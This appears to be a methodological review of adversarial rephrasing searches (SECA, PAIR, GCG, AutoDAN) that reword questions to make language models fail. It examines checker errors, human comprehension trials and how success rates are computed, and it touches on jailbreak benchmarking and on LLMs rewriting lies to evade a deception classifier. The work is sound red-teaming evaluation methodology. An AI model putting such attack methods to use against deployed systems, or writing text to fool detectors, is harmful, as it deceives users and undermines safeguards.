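SECA's checker is a language model that accepts a rewording only if it meets five criteria, one of which is two-way entailment. Liang and colleagues included the correct answer in the checker's instructions to make the judgement easier. This should help it reject the 3p question, because 12 is no longer the right answer. But it could also make the checker accept vague rewordings, since it's easier to guess what a question is meant to ask when you know the answer. The checker returns only a 1 or a 0, so researchers can't see which criterion a rejected rewording failed.

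### Why a search finds the checker's mistakes

Even when a checker rarely makes mistakes, many of the rewordings counted as successes can be ones that changed the question. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 rewordings, 100 of which change the question, and the checker accepts all 900 good ones and 25 of the bad ones. The target model answers 5 per cent of the good rewordings wrongly. On the changed questions, its answer differs from the expected one 80 per cent of the time, often because a different answer is now correct. Of the 65 rewordings counted as successes, 20 are therefore changed questions.

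| | Same question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings from the proposer | 900 | 100 |
| Accepted by the checker | 900 | 25 |
| Counted as failures of the target model | 45 | 20 |

Only 25 of the 925 accepted rewordings (2.7 per cent) are bad, but 20 of the 65 apparent failures (31 per cent) are bad. A researcher who checked a random sample of accepted rewordings would conclude that the checker was working well, even though nearly a third of the apparent failures were invalid.

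A long search makes this worse because it gives the checker more chances to err. If a search produces ten rewordings that change the question's meaning, and the checker accepts each with a probability of 25 per cent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. If all ten rewordings contain the same subtle change, the checker may accept all of them or none.

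### SECA's checker against two annotators

Liang and colleagues compared their checker's decisions with those of two human annotators. Both had at least an undergraduate education in science or engineering and could use Google and Wikipedia.

| Measure | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the accepted pairs that the annotator also considered equivalent | 0.774 | 0.677 |
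| Recall: share of the pairs the annotator considered equivalent that the checker accepted | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Share of all pairs on which checker and annotator agreed | 0.865 | 0.808 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.735 | 0.629 |

These figures fit a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. Annotator A would then have agreed with 24 of those 31 and annotator B with 21. The checker would also have accepted 7 of the 28 pairs that annotator A rejected, the same 25 per cent as in the invented example, and 10 of the 31 that annotator B rejected.

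Liang and colleagues consider this reasonably strong agreement. But the checker never rejected a pair that an annotator considered equivalent, so its only mistakes were accepting pairs it should have rejected. In a search, these mistakes do more damage than wrong rejections, because a wrongly accepted rewording can become the final result, while a wrong rejection only removes one candidate.

The SECA paper reports a semantic equivalence error of zero for its rewordings on the three models in its main comparison. That error is calculated with the same checker that had already accepted the rewordings, so it isn't independent evidence that they kept the original meaning.

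The annotators' figures allow a rough correction. SECA's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 36.86 per cent. If the same precision applied to the successful rewordings, the corrected rate would be

36.86 × 0.774 ≈ 28.5 per cent (annotator A)

36.86 × 0.677 ≈ 25.0 per cent (annotator B)

Both are well above the 10.19 per cent for the unchanged questions. Precision would have to fall to about 0.28 before the difference disappeared.

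The true rate may be lower than this. Liang and colleagues don't say how they chose the pairs for the annotators, and they didn't measure precision among the successes, where the selection problem would probably reduce it.

Other reasons suggest that the correction subtracts too much. When no rewording beats the original question, SECA returns the original, which needs no correction. When the final rewording is invalid, the model might still have failed on a valid one from an earlier round.

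For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction is clearly wrong, because it lowers SECA's success rate from 81.24 per cent to 62.9 or 55.0 per cent, below the 63.52 per cent for the unchanged questions. The model would have failed many of these questions without any rewording, so an invalid rewording is no reason to exclude them. A better correction would need people to review the rewordings that succeeded.

### Formal proof and the MathCheck audit

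Researchers can sometimes prove that two versions of a mathematical question are equivalent by writing both in the language of Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. For example, "√x ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ √x" are equivalent by definition. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this theorem when asked whether the root is at least 0 but rejected it when asked whether 0 is at most the root, a difference that a change in meaning can't explain.

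Someone still has to translate the English into symbols, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful. Thomas and Thomas provide 18 Lean proofs as examples. For most of their 657 paraphrases, they relied on other methods, including algebra software, fixed templates and expert review.

Thomas and Thomas also audited MathCheck, a 2024 benchmark whose paraphrases GPT-4-Turbo wrote. They report that MathCheck verified that the paraphrases were plausible English, but not that they were logically equivalent to the originals.

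The first audit was by hand. It covered 40 of the 129 groups, each made up of a problem and its variants, and found errors in four. Thomas and Thomas used Lean to confirm two of them:

- In one problem, Alex weighs 2 less than 4 times Grace's weight of 125, which makes 498. The paraphrase says Alex's weight is "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace". They read this as 2 × 2 × 2 × 125 − 2, or 998.
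- In the other, "four times as old as" became "four times more than". Strictly, four times more than b is 5b, not 4b.

Lean proves that 998 isn't 498, and that 5b isn't 4b when b is positive, but not what the English sentences mean. Many people use "four times more" to mean four times as much. In the remaining two groups, the paraphrase widened the question or left its time frame unclear.

The second audit automatically checked all 129 groups and flagged a paraphrase if four models all solved the original problem but at least three of them failed the paraphrase. It flagged four groups, all different from the four found by hand. The table shows how removing them changed the share of groups that each model solved in both wordings. The numbers of groups follow from the percentages.

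| Model | All 129 groups | Without the 4 flagged groups | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (123) | 98.4% (123) | 1st, unchanged |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (122) | 95.2% (119) | 2nd to 4th |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (121) | 96.8% (121) | 3rd to 2nd |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (120) | 96.0% (120) | 4th to 3rd |

The models were originally only one group apart, so removing the flagged paraphrases dropped GPT-4o two places, to last. It had solved three of them, and the other models had solved none.

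Thomas and Thomas conclude that broken paraphrases had inflated GPT-4o's score. This is true only if the paraphrases were broken, which is doubtful in at least one case. The original problem has the same numbers as the one about John's ten dogs: half an hour a day per dog for seven days, which gives 35 hours. The paraphrase changes half an hour to 30 minutes, and all four models answered 2,100, the number of minutes. If the paraphrase still asked for hours, the change of units was sound and all four models got the answer wrong.

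The automatic audit can't settle such cases. It flags questions that models answer correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, which are also the questions adversarial rephrasing is meant to find. Researchers who deleted everything it flagged would lose some of their most convincing results. The audit also misses errors when the models still give the expected answers, as they did for every error found by hand. It is therefore better used to choose which paraphrases people should review first.

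### Descriptions in place of names

Some rewordings leave the answer unchanged but make the question harder to work out. *ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) replaces names in factual questions with descriptions. "Who invented the telephone?" becomes a question about who "gifted us with the ability to converse audibly across long distance". The expected answer is still Alexander Graham Bell, but a reader first has to infer that the description refers to the telephone, although it could also refer to radio.

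This rewording would pass a test that compares only answers, since the expected answer is the same. It would fail a strict entailment test, because each question entails the other only for someone who knows which invention the description refers to.

Models did much worse on these descriptions. Without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o fell from 68.0 to 46.5 per cent accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78.9 to 36.7 per cent. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 71.3 to 42.3 per cent on a sample of 100 questions. The experiment doesn't show how much of each drop comes from the unfamiliar wording and how much from the difficulty of the added inference.

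Two other types of question in the same dataset add distractors or irrelevant details, so they aren't rewordings in the sense used here. They do show what can get past human review. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new questions, and seven undergraduates with experience in language processing reviewed and corrected them. Two independent annotators reached a kappa of 0.862, much higher than the 0.47 in *FormInv*. Even so, some of the published examples have clear faults:

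- One version of "What is the capital of Australia?" asks whether the federal city has more people than one city or rivals another. "Canberra" doesn't answer this question.
- One version of "Who wrote the novel *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*?" adds that the author is related, through her granddaughter, to the creator of a series about a young wizard. This appears to be false.
- Another version of the same question mentions Anita Loos as a contemporary of the author. Loos is the author, so the question rules out its own correct answer.

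Two annotators can agree closely and both be too lenient. The reviewers of this dataset worked with the original question and its answer, which makes it easier to miss that a reworded question no longer leads to that answer.

Researchers who include descriptions can count them separately and state which inference each one adds, so that the success rate for plain rewording doesn't depend on whether readers accept the descriptions as equivalent.

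### A checking procedure

A more reliable check combines automatic judges with human review of the successful rewordings:

1. Before the search, decide what counts as the same question. The rules should cover descriptions in place of names, added details and changes to the answer options.
2. During the search, use a checker that is a different model from the proposer and the target.
3. After the search, give every successful rewording to at least two judges that had no part in the search. If each judge independently accepted 25 per cent of changed questions, both would accept only about 6 per cent. The real figure will probably be higher, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes, as Thomas and Thomas acknowledge.
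4. Have at least two people review the successes. Mix in rewordings that the target answered correctly and some questions with deliberate changes, and don't tell the reviewers which is which or how the target answered. A third person can settle disagreements.
5. Report the rejection rate, which is the share of reviewed successes that people rejected, along with the number reviewed and how often the reviewers agreed.

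Morris and colleagues recommend asking reviewers whether the changes preserve the meaning, rather than whether the two sentences are similar, because people may call sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. They count a change as acceptable if the average rating is at least 4 out of 5.

If there are too many successes to review them all, reviewers can check a random sample, but a very small one gives an imprecise estimate of the rejection rate. If they reject 10 of 100 successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 6 to 17 per cent, whereas if they reject 2 of 20, it runs from about 3 to 30 per cent.

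The rewordings that the target answered correctly also provide a comparison. If reviewers reject 3 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the ones it answered incorrectly, many of the target's apparent failures come from the checker's mistakes.

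## Testing whether people still understand the reworded question

A reviewer who compares two questions side by side can use the original to work out what an awkward rewording means, but someone who sees only the rewording doesn't have that help. For example, the algebra question could be reworded as "Which number fails to differ from 24 once you double it?" The answer is still 12, and a careful reviewer would accept the rewording as equivalent, but some people would stumble over it. If a model stumbled too, that wouldn't show a weakness specific to models.

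Studies often run together three claims about how people respond to a rewording.

| Claim | What people do to test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Compare two wordings and judge whether they ask the same thing | Whether the new wording is clear on its own |
| Naturalness | Read a wording and judge whether a person would write it | Whether they would answer it correctly |
| Performance | Answer the question in one of the wordings | Why they get it wrong, if they do |

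Comparing how people and models generalise requires testing how well both perform. A drop in a model's accuracy from 90 to 65 per cent shows that it generalises worse than people only if people's accuracy drops less on the same rewordings.

None of the main search methods (SECA, MASTER, SPARTA and the translation rewriter trained with GRPO) appears to have a published test of whether people still understand the reworded question. For SECA, Liang and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the original and reworded questions were equivalent. The people who assessed the translation rewriter rated how natural its English was and how good the translations were.

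### Perplexity as a stand-in for clarity

Instead of asking people whether SECA's rewordings were coherent, Liang and colleagues used GPT-2's perplexity. They define the coherence error of a wording x as

max( perplexity(x) − 60, 0 )

The threshold is set at 60 to allow for the slight incoherence of prompts that people write, so a perplexity of 45 gives an error of 0 and 75 gives an error of 15. The original MMLU questions had an average error of 1.08, and SECA's rewordings averaged between 0.33 and 1.06 on the three models in the main comparison. Prompts from GCG, which appends gibberish, had average errors between 308 and 1,255. The measure easily separates English from gibberish, but it doesn't separate clear English from confusing English.

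Perplexity also measures unfamiliarity, so a limit of 60 would exclude some wordings that people understand. The earlier example "Two musical selections from the cinematic production" has an invented perplexity of 122, but any fluent speaker understands it. Liang and colleagues apply their limit only to finished rewordings, so it didn't affect their search. A researcher who used it as a filter would discard many wordings that are clear to people but unfamiliar to models, which are the ones adversarial rephrasing is meant to find. A low success rate might then result from the filter rather than the model's robustness.

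A sentence can have low perplexity and still make no sense. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for pairs of sentences where two language models disagree about which is more probable. They used nine models, from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-2, and asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in each pair they were more likely to come across. GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a far higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

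GPT-2 still matched people's choices best of the nine models. The models predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences from Reddit, and differed clearly only on the pairs selected for disagreement. Golan and colleagues also changed words in natural sentences without lowering the probability that a given model assigned to the sentence. People generally preferred the natural sentence, even when the altered one was at least as probable under the strongest models.

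SECA doesn't search for low perplexity, so its rewordings are less likely to be nonsense of this kind than those from a search that does. The participants also judged only which sentence they were more likely to encounter, and people can understand sentences they would never expect to hear.

### What people make of altered reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested all three claims on reviews of films and services that nine word-substitution methods had altered to fool DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. Each of 378 people read a mixture of original and altered reviews, labelled them as positive or negative, rated how clear they were and guessed whether a computer had altered them. They saw altered reviews next to the originals only after these tasks, when they judged whether the meaning was the same.

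The table shows the results for all nine methods combined, and separately for two of them, TextFooler and CLARE. CLARE uses a language model to suggest replacement words.

| Reviews | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |
| Altered, all methods | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
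| Altered by CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |

People labelled reviews reworded by TextFooler almost as accurately as the originals, although they suspected that a computer had altered most of the reworded ones. People found CLARE's rewordings clearer and less suspicious, but their labels were only slightly more accurate than guesses. On clarity alone, CLARE would have ranked above TextFooler.

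The overall fall of 17 points measures more than lost understanding. A label counted as correct if it matched the original review's label, so if a substitution turned a positive review negative, someone who correctly read it as negative was marked wrong. The original and altered reviews also came from different source texts, which could explain some of the gap.

We can't compare the drop in people's accuracy with a drop in the model's, because Dyrmishi and colleagues used only altered reviews that had already fooled DistilBERT. Its accuracy on them was therefore zero by selection. People did much better, at 71.9 per cent, but we can infer little from this about how either would do on altered reviews in general.

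### Rewrites aimed at people or at a classifier

Lie detection offers a closer comparison, because people and a classifier have judged the same rewritten texts. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used stories about events that the writers had either experienced or imagined. In their second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote only the imagined stories, to make them seem true. One version targeted people, and its instructions said that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. The other targeted a simple classifier based on word counts, and its instructions listed the ten word stems that mattered most to the classifier.

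A group of 302 people rated how detailed the stories were. The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between their average ratings of true and imagined stories divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A d of 0 means the two kinds of story had the same average rating.

| Imagined stories | People's ratings, d | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (first experiment, other participants) | 0.30 | 64% |
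| Rewritten to fool people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite worked on its intended target and hardly affected the other. A search against a model can therefore find text that the model misjudges and people don't, and a search against people can find the reverse. If people cope well with wordings chosen to defeat a model, the failures are specific to the model. This doesn't show that people are more robust in general, because the search didn't look for wordings that would defeat people.

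The experiment tested how well people spot lies rather than how well they understand a text. People who judged truthfulness directly, without the advice to look for detail, did no better than chance even on the unchanged stories. The rewrites could also add details, so they weren't strict paraphrases.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and the open model Llama 3.3 could reword true and false stories to change the verdict of a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each one. People made 53 per cent of the lies look true to the classifier and 52 per cent of the true stories look like lies. Llama made 91 per cent of the lies look true and 4 per cent of the true stories look like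 lies.

Much of Llama's success with lies came from paraphrasing alone. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it for a plain paraphrase, without mentioning deception, a single rewrite made 35 per cent of the lies look true. When they asked it to deceive, its first rewrite succeeded with 54 per cent.

Another 349 people checked the rewrites by judging whether each one followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Pfründer and colleagues then discarded the 70 lowest-rated human-written rewrites and none of Llama's. But a rewrite could change any detail missing from the summary and still get a high rating. No reader had to answer questions about the stories, so the study compares how well people and a model write misleading text but doesn't test how well either understands it.

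### Puzzles in altered spelling

The closest thing to the missing test is a randomised trial in *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate more. To stop models from relying on prior knowledge of the language, Khouja and colleagues replace its letters with others, using rules written by hand to preserve the patterns a solver needs.

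The altered puzzles respell the words of an unfamiliar language so that they no longer look like those of any real language, whereas a paraphrase says the same thing in other words that people already know. A model may do worse on the altered puzzles only because it can no longer use its knowledge of Welsh or Finnish. We therefore can't infer from the results how people or models handle rewording, but the same trial design could be used for reworded questions.

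Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned each of 172 English speakers with university degrees one of six easy puzzles, in either its original spelling or an altered one. Participants had up to 45 minutes and could earn a bonus for good answers. The benchmark's models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved the same puzzles.

| | Original spelling | Altered spelling | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
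| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 |
| Average of the models | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 |

By these figures, the models lost about 7 points more than people. However, the paper's main text gives a smaller drop of 8.6 points for the models on these puzzles, and reports that the reasoning models lost about as much as people. Whether models lost more than people therefore depends on which figures and which models are used.

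The drop in people's scores is uncertain too. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.041, and a regression that adjusted for differences between the puzzles gave 0.059. With about 14 people per version of each puzzle, the results vary widely from puzzle to puzzle. On the Warlpiri puzzle, people did 5 points better with altered spelling and the models did 19 points worse. On the Kabyle puzzle, people did 16 points worse and the models 4 points worse.

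Even these easy puzzles were too hard for many participants, and only half scored above chance. If someone can't solve a puzzle in either spelling, their answers don't show whether the spelling matters. People given the altered versions also seem to have spent less time on them. Khouja and colleagues suggest that the strange spelling may have made the puzzles look harder, so people put in less effort.

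### How to run the missing experiment

A trial for adversarial rephrasing could work as follows:

1. Run the search and take the final rewording of every question, whether or not the target model failed on it. If the trial included only the failures, the target's accuracy would start at zero by selection, as DistilBERT's did.
2. Have independent reviewers remove rewordings that ask a different question.
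3. Recruit people who know enough to answer most of the original questions. For university-level questions, this means people who have studied the subject.
4. Randomly decide which questions each person sees in the original wording and which in the reworded one. Nobody should see both versions of a question.
5. Record each answer and how long it took, and keep participants from searching the web or using a language model.
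6. Put both versions of every question to the target model again, in new runs, and score its answers by the same rules.

The result is the difference between the two drops:

excess drop = (model's accuracy on originals − on rewordings) − (people's accuracy on originals − on rewordings)

Suppose 200 people each answer 20 of 100 questions, ten in each wording. This gives 2,000 answers per wording. The table shows one invented result for the model and two alternative invented results for people.

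| Invented result | Original | Reworded | Drop in points | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 90% | 65% | 25 | – |
| People, if the rewordings are clear | 82% | 78% | 4 | 24 → 26 seconds |
| People, if the rewordings are confusing | 82% | 60% | 22 | 24 → 41 seconds |

If the rewordings are clear, the excess drop is 25 − 4 = 21 points, so most of the model's loss is specific to the model. If they are confusing, the excess drop is only 3 points, because the search has mainly found questions that are harder for everyone. The model's results are the same in both cases, so further testing of the model couldn't distinguish them.

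If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4-point drop would run from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The real interval would be wider, because answers to the same question or from the same person tend to be alike. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole questions and whole participants.

Response time matters because people can stay accurate by working harder. If their accuracy held at 78 per cent but they took 41 seconds instead of 26, the rewordings would be understandable but less clear than the originals. A model that had to answer immediately would then be at a disadvantage, and it would be fairer to let it reason first.

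Adding a third group of ordinary rewordings would show how much the search contributes to each drop. If most participants choose the same "wrong" option as the target model, the rewording has probably changed the question, and the reviewers should look at it again.

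## Calculating and reading a success rate

Two searches can find the same failures and report very different success rates, because researchers count in different ways. Sharma and colleagues define the rate as

success rate = (questions right in the original wording and wrong in a valid rewording) / (questions right in the original wording)

where a rewording is valid if it still asks the same question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a search produces one rewording of each of those 80. The model gets 52 valid rewordings right and 16 wrong. The other 12 rewordings ask something different, and on 10 of them the model's answer doesn't match the expected one. The table shows five ways to count these results.

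| What counts as a success | Divided by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a valid rewording | All 100 questions | 16% |
| Wrong answer to a valid rewording | The 80 questions first answered correctly | 20% |
| Wrong answer to a valid rewording | The 68 of those with a valid rewording | 23.5% |
| Unexpected answer to any rewording | The 80 questions first answered correctly | 32.5% |
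| Any unexpected answer, including the 20 original errors | All 100 questions | 46% |

Dividing by all the questions makes weak models look robust, because they have fewer correct answers to lose. On a set of 100 questions, a model that starts with 40 correct answers and loses half of them gets a rate of 20 per cent, the same as a model that starts with 80 and loses a quarter. Counting the original errors as successes has the opposite effect, because it includes mistakes the model was making before the search.

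The denominator can depend on the other models in a study. Liang and colleagues kept only questions that all their target models answered correctly, so adding a weaker model would have removed questions and changed every other model's rate.

### How tries add up

The number of tries can matter more than the denominator. If a model fails on each wording of a question with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is

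1 − (1 − p)^K

If each wording has a 5 per cent chance (p) of causing a failure, trying 10 wordings per question produces at least one failure on 40 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and trying 30 does so on 79 per cent, even though the wordings are no harder. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on attempts to get round models' safety rules, does the same calculation with p at 1 per cent and finds that 90 tries raise the rate to about 60 per cent.

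*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison from the same field in which one method succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts and another on 31 per cent. The first method had 392 tries per prompt and the second had one. Even if a single try worked only 1 per cent of the time, 392 tries would succeed on 98 per cent of prompts, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

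### Failures cluster on particular questions

Failures add up more slowly than the formula predicts, because a model is much more likely to fail on some questions than on others. The table shows three invented models that each give a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time on average.

| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 79% |
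| A tenth of the questions fail half the time, the rest never | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| One question in 20 always fails, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 399 MMLU questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly with its reasoning switched off, and tested six altered versions of each. The model failed on 193 of the 2,394 versions, or 8.1 per cent. If the failures were independent, about 40 per cent of the questions would have at least one. But the model was more likely to fail on questions where it had only narrowly preferred the right answer in the original wording, so its failures were probably concentrated on fewer questions than that. Some of the six alterations add text instead of rewording the question, so the figures for pure rewording may differ.

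The same clustering appears in the SECA results. Averaged over subjects, Llama 3.1 8B failed on the original wordings 7 per cent of the time with one answer, 34 per cent with 10 and 56 per cent with 30. The formula would predict about 50 per cent for 10 answers and nearly 90 for 30. For GPT-4.1 nano on SECA's rewordings, the rate rose only from 25 per cent with one answer to 31 with 10 and 35 with 30, because most of those rewordings either misled the model reliably or hardly ever did. Researchers therefore can't use the formula to convert a rate for 30 answers into a rate for 10, and have to measure both.

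Sampling temperature changes how successes are spread across prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 prompts from two Llama 2 models, at many decoding settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never succeeded got a small chance of success, which hardly affects the average but makes at least one success in 49 tries more likely.

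The order of the answer options can also affect whether a rewrite makes the model fail. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues tested reasoning questions from ReClor with the options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that made Qwen3-32B fail in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A researcher who tries all four orders and counts a failure in any of them has made four attempts, even with a single rewording.

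### Giving the original wording the same number of tries

If the search gets 30 chances to find a wrong answer and the original wording gets one, part of the difference comes from the extra chances. Chouldechova and colleagues show how large that part can be. An earlier study reported that 31 per cent of a set of unchanged prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B with one answer each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt at a high temperature, 83 per cent succeeded. The best of the earlier study's 17 methods had reached 88 per cent, although the two studies used different judges.

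The baseline has to be worst-case accuracy over as many ordinary rewordings as adversarial ones. This is the share of questions the model first got right that it still answers correctly in every ordinary rewording. Repeating the original question would not work as a baseline because, with fixed decoding, the model should give the same answer each time.

Even if a baseline uses equal numbers of answers, the search can still have an advantage, because a search like SECA's may try 270 rewordings before it settles on one.

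Two methods given the same number of tries can also use different amounts of computation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that helper models, gradient calculations and longer answers all add computation that a count of tries leaves out.

### Questions the model got right by luck

A search can't break an answer that was already wrong, which is a reason to keep only the questions a model answered correctly. But some of those answers were correct by chance, and the model is unlikely to get all of those questions right again.

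Suppose a test has 160 questions with four options each. A model reliably gets 80 right and guesses on the other 80, getting 20 of those right. The researcher keeps the 100 questions with correct answers. In a new wording, the model guesses again on the 20 it had guessed correctly and gets 15 wrong, which gives a success rate of 15 per cent. It also gets 15 of the 60 discarded questions right by guessing, so its accuracy on the whole test hasn't changed. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group selected for its high scores tends to score lower the next time, even if nothing else has changed.

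The effect occurs even when decoding isn't random. *Position* (2025), an argument for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, treats the original wording as one of many ways to phrase a question. It compares the model's result on that wording with the model's average result on the others. If researchers keep only the questions that the model got right in the original wording, they select those where that wording happened to work, so the average over the others will tend to be lower.

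Such a filter still lets through questions that the model answers unreliably, because the correct letter can be the most probable one without being close to certain. In SECA's data, the two Llama 3 models failed on 1 to 13 per cent of individual answers, depending on the subject, when they answered the original questions again with random sampling.

One simple remedy is to keep only questions that the model answers correctly several times in a row. In the invented test, requiring five correct answers would remove nearly all the guesses, since the chance of guessing right five times is about 1 in 1,000. Another is to select questions with one set of answers and measure the baseline with a new set, so that lucky guesses during selection don't inflate the baseline. With fixed decoding, both remedies require several ordinary wordings of each question instead of repeated answers.

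### Questions about a supplied document

Sharma and colleagues give the most detailed success rates for recent commercial models. They reword the question but keep the document fixed, as if a search engine had returned the same passages for every wording. All the models use fixed decoding, so any change in the answer should come from the rewording.

The questions come from three datasets. FailSafeQA's are about long financial filings, and ANAH-v2's are about events, places and public figures. In the part of FaithEval that Sharma and colleagues used, the documents are deliberately false, so a model has to follow the text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

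The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges whether each rewording and the original entail each other, and whether the answer is faithful to the document. An answer counts as faithful only if it passes all five tests, which include making no unsupported claims and not contradicting the text. The equivalence check is more lenient than SECA's original one because its instructions allow a rewording to add information that is important to the question and doesn't contradict it.

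Sharma and colleagues tested five models through commercial services with two black-box searches. One is a version of SECA that uses the judge's grades instead of probabilities. In the other, PAIR, a language model writes a rewording, is shown how the judge graded the target's answer, and tries again. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with PAIR first and SECA second.

| Target model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
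|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24 / 16 | 16 / 14 | 35 / 47 |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 / 25 | 18 / 22 | 50 / 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 / 25 | 22 / 24 | 42 / 70 |
| GPT-5-chat | 21 / 16 | 24 / 10 | 46 / 57 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12 / 51 | 18 / 40 | 42 / 57 |

The rates range from 10 to 70 per cent, and every model failed most often on the false documents. SECA had the highest rate, against GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, where the model's share of faithful answers fell from 72 to 22 per cent.

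SECA beat PAIR in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but it was allowed up to 450 rewordings per question, compared with 50 for PAIR, although it stopped early when it made no progress. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often the same models fail on an equal number of ordinary rewordings, so we can't tell from the table how much either search contributed.

Some of the published examples are convincing. In one FaithEval document, farmers in Wyoming get rid of the local hawks and their chickens become healthier. Gemini gave the document's answer when asked what would most likely happen after the hawks had gone. But it replied that it couldn't answer from the passages when asked instead for "the most probable subsequent event".

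Other cases are less clear-cut. One original question is about the initial suspected cause of an earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. According to the document, experts later disagreed with the first explanation. The rewording drops "initial" and uses "the leading theory" instead. MiniMax M2.1 responded that it couldn't answer, which is reasonable for a question about a disputed cause.

In another example, GPT-5-nano lists five firms when asked for all the subsidiaries of a bank's parent company. When the question is reworded to ask what the company's subsidiaries are, the model lists three. The two missing firms are subsidiaries of the bank itself, so the shorter answer is defensible.

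### Swapping words or rewriting the question

Sharma and colleagues also tested two methods that swap individual words on the five open models (Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 4B and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). They adapted GCG to replace words in the question instead of appending gibberish. AutoDAN replaces words with synonyms. The table averages the success rates over the 15 combinations of model and dataset and gives the median perplexity of the altered questions.

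| Method | How it changes the question | Average success rate | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Swaps in synonyms | 2% | 233 |
| GCG | Swaps words, guided by gradients | 11% | 695 |
| PAIR | Rewrites the question, guided by the judge's grades | 21% | 73 |
| SECA, gray-box | Rewrites the question, guided by probabilities | 34% | 99 |

The two methods that rewrite whole questions succeeded more often and produced more predictable English. Word swaps could also mislead the models, but they usually changed the question's meaning. In a separate test on FaithEval, GCG made Gemma 3 1B give an unfaithful answer to 80 per cent of the questions. This rate fell to 20 per cent after the equivalence judge removed invalid rewordings. Loosening the similarity threshold during the search raised the unfiltered rate to as much as 100 per cent but didn't raise the filtered rate. The percentages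 are consistent with a sample of only about 15 questions, so they are rough, but they show how much a success rate can depend on whether invalid rewordings are counted.

The judge also accepted some invalid swaps. In one GCG success, "the total number of shares of common stock" became "the total number per share of common stock", which no longer makes sense. Llama 3.1 8B's output was that it couldn't answer, but the example still counts as a model failure.

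Larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead. SECA's success rate on FaithEval was 35 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 61 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version, while on the financial filings it was about a third for both. The comparison covers a narrow range of models because Sharma and colleagues tested only smaller, non-reasoning ones to limit the computing required.

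### Checking the accuracy against the success rate

Sharma and colleagues report a second measure, adversarial accuracy, which is the share of all questions whose rewording is valid and gets a faithful answer. An invalid rewording therefore lowers the accuracy even if the model answered it correctly. In the invented example of 100 questions, adversarial accuracy is 52 per cent, 28 points below the original 80. Of those 28 points, 16 come from failures on valid rewordings and 12 from rewordings that changed the question.

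If every rewording is valid and no wrong answer turns right, the two measures should fit together:

adversarial accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − success rate)

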